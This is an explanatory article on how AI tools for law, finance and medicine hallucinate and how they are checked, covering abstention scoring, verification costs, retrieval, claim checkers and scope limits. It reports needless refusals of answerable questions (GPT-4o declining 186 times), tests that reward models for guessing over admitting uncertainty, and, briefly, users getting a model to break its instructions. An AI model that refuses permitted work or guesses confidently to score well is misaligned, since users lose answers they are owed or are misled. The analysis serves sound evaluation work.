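Developers could train models to decline more often, but most of the usual tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

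Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One model declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the other declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The cautious model therefore got 22% right and the guessing model 24%, so the guessing model would rank higher on accuracy even though it made almost three times as many errors.

Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive. If a search finds nothing useful, a model trained to score well on such tests still gains by guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in Nature in May, notes that hallucinations persist in the best models despite retrieval, consistency checks and training on human feedback.

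### When a tool should decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state how confident a model must be before it answers. Call this threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's confidence in its answer is c, its expected score from answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when c is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

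At t = 0.99 the penalty is 99, so a single wrong answer cancels out 99 right ones. A model that is 98% sure expects to lose a point by answering:

0.98 − 0.02 × 99 = −1

At 99% confidence the model's expected gain from answering is zero, and at 99.5% it is half a point. Under ordinary grading the model should answer in all three cases.

The rule is meant for tests, but a vendor could use the same arithmetic to set a tool's confidence threshold. The penalty is then the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit from a right one. Suppose a right answer about a loan saves a bank $20 of staff time and a wrong one costs it $1,980 in refunds and complaints. The penalty is 99, so the bank's chatbot should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general tests, since the harm depends on the question and the user. A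 vendor that serves one profession knows more about its users and their questions, although a single threshold would still be crude.

The rule works only if the tool's confidence is reliable, meaning that answers given with 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law and found them dependable on established contract principles and older cases but poor on recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. The rate of errors made with high confidence peaked at 31.7%. A threshold would have let those errors through, and the high confidence would have given a lawyer more reason to believe them.

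Later training may make this problem worse. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking calibration through a model's behaviour instead of its stated confidence. A tester would set several confidence thresholds and see whether the model's errors fall as they should when the threshold rises.

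A drawback of abstention is that tools also decline questions they could have answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test of three older OpenAI models on 50 items. Combining instructions with an enforced check kept hallucinations to between 0% and 4%. But under this combination, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o also declined 10% of the items they had enough information to answer, and instructions alone had already brought their hallucinations to zero.

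Training can ease the trade-off. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The experiments included mathematics problems, whose answers a program can mark as right or wrong. To train a model the same way on legal advice, a developer would first need a reliable way to mark the advice.

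### How small errors add up in a long answer

A threshold may apply to each claim or to a whole answer, and the difference is large. Suppose each claim has the same probability p of being hallucinated, and an error in one claim doesn't affect the others. The chance that a given claim is sound is 1 − p. The chance that all n claims in an answer are sound is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so:

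answer-level rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of claims are hallucinated, about 10% of ten-claim answers and about 39% of fifty-claim memos contain a hallucination. For only 1% of twenty-claim answers to contain one, no more than about one claim in 2,000 can be hallucinated.

The formula fits real results fairly well when errors are rare. Das and colleagues tested combinations of search methods and language models on questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a national civil code. The table compares the formula's predictions with their results for two systems that use BM25, a keyword search method.

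| Model and documents | Claim-level rate | Average claims per answer | Predicted answer-level rate | Observed answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GDPR | 1.5% | 17.9 | 24% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5, civil code | 1.2% | 7.5 | 9% | 8.3% |
| Llama3-8B, civil code | 17.9% | 6.1 | 70% | 45.8% |

GPT-5's claim-level rates on the two sets of documents were almost the same, but its answers about the GDPR were more than twice as likely to contain a hallucination, mostly because they were longer. A vendor could therefore lower its answer-level rate just by shortening its answers, though they might then omit more.

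The predictions are all too high, partly because errors cluster in the same answers. Llama3-8B, a much smaller model, gave 168 answers about the civil code. Of these, 91 contained no hallucinated claims, 33 contained one and 44 contained two or more. The 77 faulty answers averaged two hallucinated claims each. If the same errors had been spread evenly, more answers would have contained at least one. Differences in length also lower the observed share of faulty answers, because a few very long answers raise the average number of claims without adding many faulty ones.

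Errors can cluster within an answer because one mistake can lead to others. If the search returns the wrong law, every claim based on it may be wrong. If a user asks how to file something with a public register that doesn't exist, a tool that accepts the premise may invent the form, the deadline and the fee. If every claim in each faulty answer is wrong, the answer-level error rate equals the claim-level rate. If no answer has more than one error, the answer-level rate is the claim-level rate multiplied by the number of claims per answer. For GPT-5 on the GDPR, these limits are 1.5% and about 27%, and the observed answer-level rate of 20.1% is much closer to the upper limit.

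Das and colleagues found that most faulty answers contained just one hallucinated claim, although one system gave an answer with nine. Isolated errors are hard to catch with spot checks, because a reader can verify ten claims, find them all correct and still miss a false eleventh. Spot checks work reasonably well when errors cluster, since finding one gives the reader good reason to distrust the whole answer.

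### How many missed errors a task can bear

A professional who checks a draft will catch some of its errors, so the cost depends on the ones that get through. Let S be the value of the time the tool saves on a task, C the cost of checking and correcting the output, q the share of tasks in which a serious error gets past the check and L the average loss from such an error. Over many tasks, the tool pays for itself only if:

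S − C > q × L

Take an invented example. A tool saves a lawyer $600 worth of time on a brief. The lawyer spends $225 worth of time checking it, which leaves $375. A serious error that reaches the court costs the firm $50,000 in sanctions, lost fees and repairs. The firm comes out ahead only if:

q < $375 / $50,000 = 0.75%

So the share of briefs with a serious error that the lawyer missed has to be below one in 133. If 5% of the drafts contain a serious error, the lawyer has to catch it in more than 85% of those drafts. If 20% do, the lawyer has to catch it in more than 96% of them.

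More checking lowers q but raises C. Suppose errors get through in 1% of briefs, and the firm loses $125 per brief on average. A second review costs $150 and cuts the error rate to 0.4%. Expected losses from errors fall from $500 to $200 per brief, and the firm now gains $25 per brief. A third review at the same price could save at most $200, so it would have to catch at least three-quarters of the remaining errors to be worthwhile. Eventually, further checking costs more than the errors it prevents, and a firm that wanted q to be exactly zero would go well past that point.

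The calculation so far assumes that a lawyer working without AI makes no errors, which biases it against the tool. If 0.5% of the firm's briefs would have contained an equally costly error anyway, the tool pays for itself as long as q stays below 1.25%. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, similarly warns against "illogically holding AI to a different standard" from people, whose deficiencies the legal system already accepts.

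But the averages can also make a tool look safer than it is, because no amount of time saved on briefs would make up for a lost licence. The firm's calculation also leaves out losses to other people. A client who loses a home because of a missed deadline may recover only part of the loss from the firm, and a patient harmed by a wrong dose may recover nothing. If L includes only the firm's own losses, the error rate that looks acceptable will be too high.

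### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that as AI makes legal work faster, lawyers have a correspondingly greater duty to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. Austin (2026), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, expresses the idea as a formula in which the net value of AI equals the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification. In the invented example, the net value is $375 before any losses from missed errors.

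Yuvaraj gives three reasons for this. AI models don't understand whether a statement is true, users can't see how a model reached its answer, and lawyers must stand behind the accuracy of everything they produce. In a commentary for a general audience, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he adds that mistakes harm clients more as lawyers come to trust AI more, which makes checking more important. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he doesn't expect automated checks to solve the problem, because the checking software may have the same two flaws as the models.

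Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis, and critics have criticized the lack of measurements behind it. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that he has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to check than cases found in other ways. It also argues that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues and experts, that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from nothing, and that he gives too little weight to human error and to newer tools that search legal databases and validate citations.

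A lawyer with more than three decades in practice responded to these points in a comment below the article, arguing that conventional research leads to real cases, whereas a lawyer may waste a long time looking for one that AI invented. A complete citator largely removes that problem. The commenter's point about omissions is harder to answer, because a lawyer can check the ten cases in a memo by reading them but may have to redo the research to find out whether an eleventh is missing.

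This suggests that the paradox holds when an answer is not much easier to confirm than to find. If a tool finds the one clause in a 300-page contract that caps the supplier's liability, a lawyer can read the clause in a minute. If the tool reports that the contract has no such clause, the lawyer has to read all 300 pages or trust it. Yuvaraj doesn't show that checking time must rise as fast as the time saved, but for some tasks it clearly does. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) instead divides the work by its stakes, with light checking for minor tasks and heavy checking for core legal work. But the stakes of a task don't always match how long its answer takes to confirm.

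*From Process to Evidence* (2026) sets out five options for a lawyer when checking is expensive:

1. Decline the task.
2. Do it without the tool.
3. Split it up, and use the tool only for the parts where its reliability is known and the lawyer can check the output.
4. Check everything, even if that means redoing the work.
5. Check what is practical, accept the remaining risk and certify the result.

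The paradox describes the fourth option, where the time saved disappears. The third is usually the most promising because it limits the tool to parts of the job that are quick to confirm. The break-even calculation applies to the fifth, and the article warns that a lawyer who chooses it may still be liable. The article rules out relying on a tool without any verification or review.

Vos agrees with Yuvaraj that people must check everything AI produces before they use it, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He considers the argument from hallucinations "entirely flawed", because a lawyer who submits false material deserves punishment whether it came from a trainee or a machine. He also thinks critics overlook the hours AI saves on chronologies, translations and basic research. Both positions depend on how long the checks take, which neither of them measures.

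Better tools may not settle the dispute. If a tool makes fewer errors, reviewers will find fewer and may check less carefully. Vos himself wonders how much time judges will spend checking a machine's advice as their confidence in it grows. The tool's error rate could fall by half while q in the break-even formula hardly changes, because reviewers miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

### How many clean trials show that errors are rare

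A firm that needs q to stay below 0.75% has to test whether it does. Finding no errors is encouraging, but it is weak evidence if the test is short. If the true error rate is r, the chance of n trials in a row without an error is (1 − r)^n, the same expression that gives the chance of an answer with no false claims. Statisticians often calculate the error rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. They can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that. For more than about 30 trials, this upper limit is close to 3/n.

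Under the rule of three, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out, with 95% confidence, a complication rate above 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. To show with the same confidence that an AI tool's error rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total.

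The rule can be combined with the break-even example, in which the firm has $375 left after checking each brief:

| Loss from a missed error | Highest acceptable rate of missed errors | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 7.5% | 40 |
| $50,000 | 0.75% | 400 |
| $500,000 | 0.075% | 4,000 |

A small law firm could run 40 trials in a few weeks. If an expert takes half an hour to grade each output, 4,000 trials would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and the vendor may well have changed the model by then. The tools that most have to be shown to have a very low error rate are therefore the hardest to test. A perfect score on a small test is not enough to show this. Two models had no hallucinations in the 50-item abstention test described above, but 50 trials without one are still compatible with an error rate of 6%.

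The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises using this limit as an estimate because it is deliberately pessimistic, and the pessimism accumulates when several limits are combined. If a hospital applied the rule separately to a scribe's transcription, summary and coding, then added the three limits, the total would overstate the likely risk.

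On the other hand, the limit is too low if the graders miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on the harms of medical treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harmful events before trusting a report that there were none. If graders notice only half of a tool's errors, the limit after 3,000 trials with no detected errors is 0.2%, not 0.1%. The trials should also resemble the tool's real work.

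Finally, the trials have to be independent. At 17.9 claims per answer, a vendor could collect 3,000 correct claims from only 168 answers. But errors cluster within answers, so those claims aren't 3,000 independent trials. If the vendor counts answers instead, the same error-free test shows only that fewer than about 1.8% of answers contain an error.

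## How tools ground answers in sources and check them

Each tool a vendor adds to a language model works better against some kinds of error than others, so a tool can catch every invented case and still miss cases that the model has misread.

A question from Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools illustrates how the parts of such a tool work together. A user asks whether, in the Sixth Circuit (the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee), the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Vendors publish few technical details. LexisNexis, for instance, advertises at least "five crucial checkpoints" for every prompt. The table therefore describes a typical design, not a particular product.

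| Step | What the software does | Error it helps prevent | Error it can let through or create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | Picks out the statute, the court and the issue | A search on the wrong topic | A lost condition, or a false premise that nobody corrects |
| Search a curated collection | Finds a few dozen passages on disability and commuting | An answer from the model's memory alone | A leading case that the search misses |
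| Rank the passages | Moves the most relevant few to the top | Distraction by loosely related text | A similar case from the wrong court in first place |
| Draft the answer | Writes from the top passages | Fabrication, since the model has real text to work from | Misread passages, and gaps filled from memory |
| Attach and check citations | Links statements to cases and looks the cases up | Invented and overruled cases | Misgrounding |
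| Check the claims | Compares each statement with its source | Unsupported statements | Missed errors, and false alarms about sound statements |
| Display the sources | Shows the passages beside the answer | Errors that a reader can see by comparing the two | Unearned trust; omissions |

Interpretation is hardest when a question depends on earlier ones or contains a mistake. A bank chatbot has to expand "and if I repay it early?" into a complete question before it can search, and if it gets the customer's mortgage wrong, it will find the fee for another product. Magesh and colleagues asked Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court decision that legalised same-sex marriage. The tool did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case.

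### How search ranks passages

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025), a test of financial question answering by two Amazon researchers, used passages of 500 characters, or about 80 words. Short passages make precise matches easier, but a fee and its waiver may end up in different passages. If the search finds only the fee, the model's answer can match its source and still mislead the customer.

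Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, and rare words count for more. In a simple version, a word's weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of passages divided by the number that contain the word. Suppose a collection has 10,000 passages, of which 100 contain "commute", 500 contain "accommodate" and 2,000 contain "employer". The weights are 4.6, 3.0 and 1.6. BM25, the most common formula, also gives each repetition of a word less credit than the one before and adjusts for passage length.

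Embedding search compares meanings. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then calculates the cosine of the angle between the question's list and the passage's list, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an illustration. Let the first stand for travel to work and the second for criminal punishment, and let the question be (5, 1). For a passage at (4, 2), the score is:

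(5 × 4 + 1 × 2) / (√26 × √20) = 0.96

These are the scores for three made-up passages:

| Passage | Keyword score | Embedding | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An employer need not change how a disabled worker travels to the office." (Sixth Circuit) | 1.6 | (4, 2) | 0.96 |
| "An employer may have to accommodate a disabled worker's commute." (another appeals court) | 9.2 | (6, 1) | 1.00 |
| "The governor may commute the sentence of an employer convicted of fraud." | 6.2 | (1, 5) | 0.38 |

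Keyword search ranks the passage about the governor above the Sixth Circuit passage because it doesn't distinguish the two senses of "commute" or match "commute" with "travels". Embedding search ranks these two correctly. But both methods put the other court's passage first, although courts in the Sixth Circuit don't have to follow it. Magesh and colleagues say retrieval is hard in law partly because a decision's relevance depends on the court, the date and any special conditions, as well as on its wording. Filtering by court would fix this example if the tool identified the right court from the question.

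Keyword search is still useful for exact strings such as section numbers, and many tools combine the two methods. Some then apply a reranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together. This is more accurate than comparing two lists of numbers but slower, so the tool reranks only a shortlist. Akinfaderin and Subramanian compared several combinations on company filings, with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, writing the answers:

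| Search method | Relevant passages found in the top three | Factual correctness of answers |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| BM25 and reranking | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Both methods combined | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Both methods combined, and reranking | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| Embeddings | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| Embeddings and reranking | 66.7% | 52.4% |

Better search clearly helped here, but the test was tiny. It covered filings from four companies, and the scores suggest about 21 questions, since nearly all of them are multiples of 1/21 or 1/42. Keyword search was weak in this test but worked well with GPT-5 in Das and colleagues' test on the GDPR, perhaps because legal questions tend to use the same words as the statute.

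### When the passages don't contain the answer

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models of several sizes the right reference text for each question, and the answers were consistently more likely to contain enough correct information. Real searches often return less useful text. Magesh and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which irrelevant passages that looked relevant made answers to general questions worse. They expect the problem to be greater in law, where a rule from the wrong state or decade can read almost exactly like the right one.

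Even when the search finds the right passage, the model may not follow it. Magesh and colleagues warn that the model may stick to the general rule when a narrow exception applies. Its training data probably contained far more text about the general rule.

Bank chatbots have a related problem when the answer is missing from the collection. Cho and colleagues had two models answer 404 questions from conversations about Korean finance. For some questions, all the passages resembled the question but none answered it. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an answer anyway in 44 cases and GPT-4o in 14. GPT-4o more often made the opposite error, refusing 186 times when the answer was in the passages, compared with 3 times for Gemini. Both models are more than a year old, but the test shows that the same search system can produce unsupported answers with one model and needless refusals with another.

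### Checking citations

A citation checker finds text formatted as a citation and looks up the volume, series and page in a database of decisions. The nonprofit Free Law Project's checker matches citations against more than 18 million in its CourtListener database and flags those it can't find, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A checker should also compare the names of the parties, because a model can attach an invented name to another case's volume and page. A person still has to look at the flagged citations, since some may be real decisions that the database lacks.

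Unlike a citator, a lookup can't flag an overruled case. Neither can show whether the case supports the argument, and the only remedy Hicks lists for that is careful reading.

Even a clean report from a citator can be misleading. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer in which Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from Planned Parenthood v. Casey, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool linked to another case that described Casey's test. No court had overturned that case, so a citator check would have found nothing wrong.

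### Checking each claim with a second model

A tool can look for misgrounding automatically by splitting the draft into separate claims and giving each one, with its source, to a second model. The second model classifies the claim as supported by the source, contradicted by it or neither. If the draft gives the fee for repaying a mortgage as 1% but the loan agreement gives it as 3%, the second model should report a contradiction. The tool can then delete the claim, rewrite it or warn the user.

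The checkers make many errors. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues compared several on answers to questions about written policies. They had made some of the answers faulty, for example by reversing a conclusion or leaving out a necessary condition. MiniCheck, a model built for fact-checking, approved 35% of the faulty answers and 84% of the sound ones. RefChecker, which extracts claims and then checks them, approved 25% of the faulty answers and 76% of the sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to judge strictly by logic, approved only 6% of the faulty answers but also only 35% of the sound ones. Most of the researchers work for Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, and were comparing these checkers with their own product. An independent test might rank the checkers differently, but would probably still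 show a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms.

K-FinHallu, Cho and colleagues' benchmark, tests checkers on conversations about finance. The researchers had language models write 202 conversations of four to eight turns from documents published by a Korean financial regulator and a consumer agency. They then inserted hallucinations of five types:

- **Contradictory:** the answer conflicts with the documents or with an earlier turn.
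- **Unverifiable:** the answer adds something the documents don't support.
- **Irrelevant:** the answer doesn't address the question.
- **False acceptance:** the model answers although the passages don't contain the answer.
- **False refusal:** the model declines although they do.

Annotators reviewed and corrected the results. The finished test has 808 items, half of them with a hallucination in the last answer.

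The best checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 84% of the hallucinations, and 88% of its flags were correct. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, caught 96%, but only because it flagged almost everything. Larger models in one family caught more wrong numbers and altered qualifiers than smaller ones, but hardly any more misused financial terms.

Alarms would be less reliable in ordinary use, where probably far fewer than half of the answers contain hallucinations. The results imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 11% of the sound answers. If a bank's chatbot gave 1,000 answers, 50 of them with a hallucination, Gemini would flag 42 of the 50 and about 106 of the 950 sound answers at the same rates. About seven in ten alarms would be false, and staff reviewing them might soon stop taking them seriously.

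Training a checker for its field can make it more accurate. Cho and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on conversations similar to those in the test but based on other institutions' documents. It sorted 89.6% of answers into the right category, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5, the best of the untrained models. Without examples of the reasoning behind each label, the trained model reached only 82.2%. The trained model had an advantage because the same process produced the errors in its training and test data. Naturally occurring errors may look different.

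General-purpose hallucination detectors seem to work poorly in medicine. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) reports that they failed on clinical hallucinations in the group's earlier work on summaries of clinical text. Detectors that the group trained on clinical text with controlled facts also worked on real clinical errors.

Detectors that use a model's internal activity have a similar weakness. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors in six fields, including law and finance, on five small open models. On average, a detector gave a wrong answer a higher risk score than a right one 78% of the time in the field it was trained on and 56% of the time in the others. Guessing would give 50%. The tasks were mostly classification or multiple choice, and any wrong answer counted as a hallucination, so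 the result may not hold for long answers. A hospital should still ask a vendor for results on clinical notes, since a checker's score on general questions is a poor guide to how well it works on them.

### Removing doubtful claims to meet a target

Conformal factuality uses imperfect scores like these to meet an error limit that the user chooses. If the limit, called α, is 10%, the method removes enough claims that at least 90% of answers should contain no false claim. It has five steps:

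1. People or a model label every claim in n sample answers as true or false.
2. A scoring program rates how well the sources support each claim.
3. For each sample answer, the software finds the lowest cutoff that would remove all its false claims.
4. It sorts these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks number k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. It removes every claim in a new answer that scores below the chosen cutoff.

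The guarantee is:

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

If the new question comes from the same mix as the samples, the cutoff its answer needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chosen cutoff has at least a k/(n + 1) chance of being high enough. With 30 samples and a 90% target, k is 28, and 28/31 is just over 90%.

The guarantee depends on the labels being correct and on new questions being exchangeable with the samples, meaning that nothing systematic separates them. It holds even with poor scores, but the software then has to remove many true claims to get rid of the false ones.

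Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much of an answer this kind of filtering removes. They tested two small models on three sets of general-knowledge questions, with up to three rounds of search per question. Before filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, filtering raised that share to 96–97%, but it kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty.

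An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims, so the guarantee is much weaker for the answers people actually read. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini gave a non-empty answer only 9.7% of the time, and just 71.7% of those answers were fully supported, far below the 95% a user might assume.

Some of the claims were lost because the samples were small. Rehman and Yeh used 30 labelled answers at a time, so for a 95% target the formula picked the last position in the list (k = 30), and the most difficult sample set the cutoff for everything else. A 99% target needs at least 99 labelled answers, and a 99.9% target needs at least 999. With fewer, the formula picks a position beyond the end of the list, and the only safe course is to delete every claim. The trade-off remained when Rehman (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, included a newer model, GPT-6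 Luna, in a similar test. Stricter targets again meant fewer claims and more empty answers.

The assumption about new questions is easy to break. Chen and colleagues set the cutoff using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a different model. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target in some tests, most clearly in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding such false claims to the samples brought the share back up, but also produced many more empty answers. A vendor that switches to a new model or enters a new area of law should therefore label a new set of samples, which is expensive if lawyers or doctors do the labelling.

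The method can also mislead by deleting information the reader needs. In the mortgage answer, it might keep "the customer may repay in full at any time", which scores well, but delete "for a fee of 3%", which scores badly. Every remaining claim would be true, but the customer wouldn't learn about the fee from the answer.

### Checking answers against written rules

When a bank has written down its fees and conditions, a tool can check an answer by formal logic. AWS sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. As An and colleagues describe it, language models first translate the written policy into logical rules, which the customer's staff can review and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (what the customer has said) and a conclusion (what the chatbot has said). A solver, a program that works out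 whether logical statements can all be true together, then gives one of four main verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises guarantee the conclusion |
| Invalid | The rules and premises rule the conclusion out |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |

If the three translations disagree, the service reports the ambiguity instead.

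An and colleagues illustrate this with the ticket rules of an imaginary park. A low-season ticket costs $37.50. Seniors get 40% off, or 25% off if they pay partly with credits, which cost $0.60 each and are worth $1. A discount carries a $10 fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. That is true without credits, when the visit costs $35.75, but buying 15 credits brings the total down to about $35.34. The solver returned "satisfiable" and gave an example of each outcome. Two Claude models that judged the same answer without a solver wrongly accepted it.

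The solver's logic is exact, but the translations it works from can contain errors. In the policy test described above, the service approved 10 of 558 faulty answers, far fewer than most of the other checkers did, but it also approved only 169 of 1,131 sound ones, or 15%. An and colleagues report this as 99.4% "soundness", because the 10 wrong approvals were 0.6% of all 1,689 decisions. By that measure, a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 5.6% were faulty. That share would be lower if fewer of the answers being checked were faulty. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were faulty, the same approval rates would make about 0.6% of approved answers wrong.

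AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Most buyers would take "accuracy" to mean the share of all verdicts that were right, which was 42.4% in the policy test.

AWS's researchers defend the low approval rate by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than a referral to a person. They also suggest using the checker's verdicts to improve answers. In a test on policies from six businesses, a model revised its answers in response to the feedback, and the share judged valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. However, the same checker decided which answers were valid, so some of the gain may have come from answers that were more likely to pass the check but no more accurate.

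On an airline's refund policy, several hours of human corrections to the rules raised the approval rate for sound answers from 25% to 45.5% and eliminated the two wrong approvals. The test had only 62 items, and the reviewers had used some of them while making the corrections. They also found questions that the policy didn't settle and that no solver can resolve until the airline decides, such as whether passengers delayed by five hours could get a refund if they had still flown.

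Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a way to automatically find errors in translations of rules into logic. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two logical versions mean the same. They tried this on statutes, including the Texas Transportation Code. A mismatch reveals an error, but the check could miss a misreading that appears in both versions.

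AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. The service checks only statements that the rules have variables for. In one example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note, and the claim might pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service works only in American English. It also reports problems without blocking the answer, so the bank has to program what happens next. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS announced tools that make the rules easier to improve, and acknowledged that the results depend on how well the customer defines the rules.

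This approach suits repayment fees and eligibility rules much better than it does the question about commuting. A program could record that employers must make "reasonable" accommodations, but it couldn't work out what a court would consider reasonable.

### Leaving calculations to code

Language models can get arithmetic wrong even when they have the right figures, so some tools have the model write a formula and use ordinary code to calculate the result. To calculate a 3% fee on a $250,000 balance, the model would pass "0.03 × 250000" to a calculator and put the answer, $7,500, in its reply. The calculation also leaves a record that a bank's staff can check.

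Akinfaderin and Subramanian gave their best search system a calculator, a Python programming environment and web search, and its factual correctness rose from 52.4% to 90.4%. They added all three at once and also let the model work in several steps, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the code. Adding more than 80 accounting, regulatory and mathematical rules to the prompt raised the score to 94.7%, but that 4.3-point gain is less than one question if the test had about 21. A formal logic system had generated the rules, but they served only as guidance in the prompt, and no solver checked the model's answers.

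Code can also give a wrong answer without making an arithmetic error, for example if the model calculates a fee from the original loan amount instead of the current balance. The choice of formula matters too. Akinfaderin and Subramanian describe their system dividing a company's net income by its total assets to find the return on assets, but one of their own rules uses average total assets. Both definitions are common, and a fast-growing company will look more profitable under the one that uses average assets. For everyday fees and ratios, a bank can avoid this risk by writing the formula itself and leaving the model to find the inputs.

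### Showing the sources

Finally, the tool shows its sources to the user, who may be the only one able to catch errors the software missed. A highlighted paragraph is far quicker to check than a link to a 40-page judgment. The system in *VERAFI* had to cite the page and section for each figure it used, which helps an analyst trace one number.

Links can also make a wrong answer look more reliable. Magesh and colleagues criticize the answer based on Casey because its real, valid citation gave the reader a false sense of security. A link also can't reveal a passage that the search never found. A tool can make such omissions easier to spot by showing what it searched for, which courts and dates it covered and which passages it rejected. A lawyer who sees that the search on commuting covered only decisions before 2015 knows to look for later ones.

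## How tools limit their scope and build in human sign-off

Every check on an AI tool's answers misses some errors, so vendors and their customers also limit what the tool may do and decide when a person has to approve its output. These measures can prevent harm even when the model is wrong, but they make the tool slower and less useful.

### Narrow task lists

The AI in Nolla Derm, an app that prescribes acne treatments in Utah, can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It bases its choice on photos of the patient's face and structured medical information. The app serves only adults and doesn't cover severe acne.

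The list prevents fabrication, since the AI can't prescribe a drug that isn't on it. But if the AI mistakes another rash for acne, or the patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, it may still prescribe a real treatment that is wrong for her. A pharmacist would spot an invented drug at once but might see nothing odd about a common acne cream.

A developer can write a limit into the model's instructions or enforce it with separate software. The second is safer because a persistent user may get a model to break its instructions. Doctronic, an AI service that has handled prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026, is not allowed to start or change a treatment or to renew a controlled drug. Outside testers who tried to misuse it found potential weaknesses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but the service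 has hard stops against dispensing controlled drugs.

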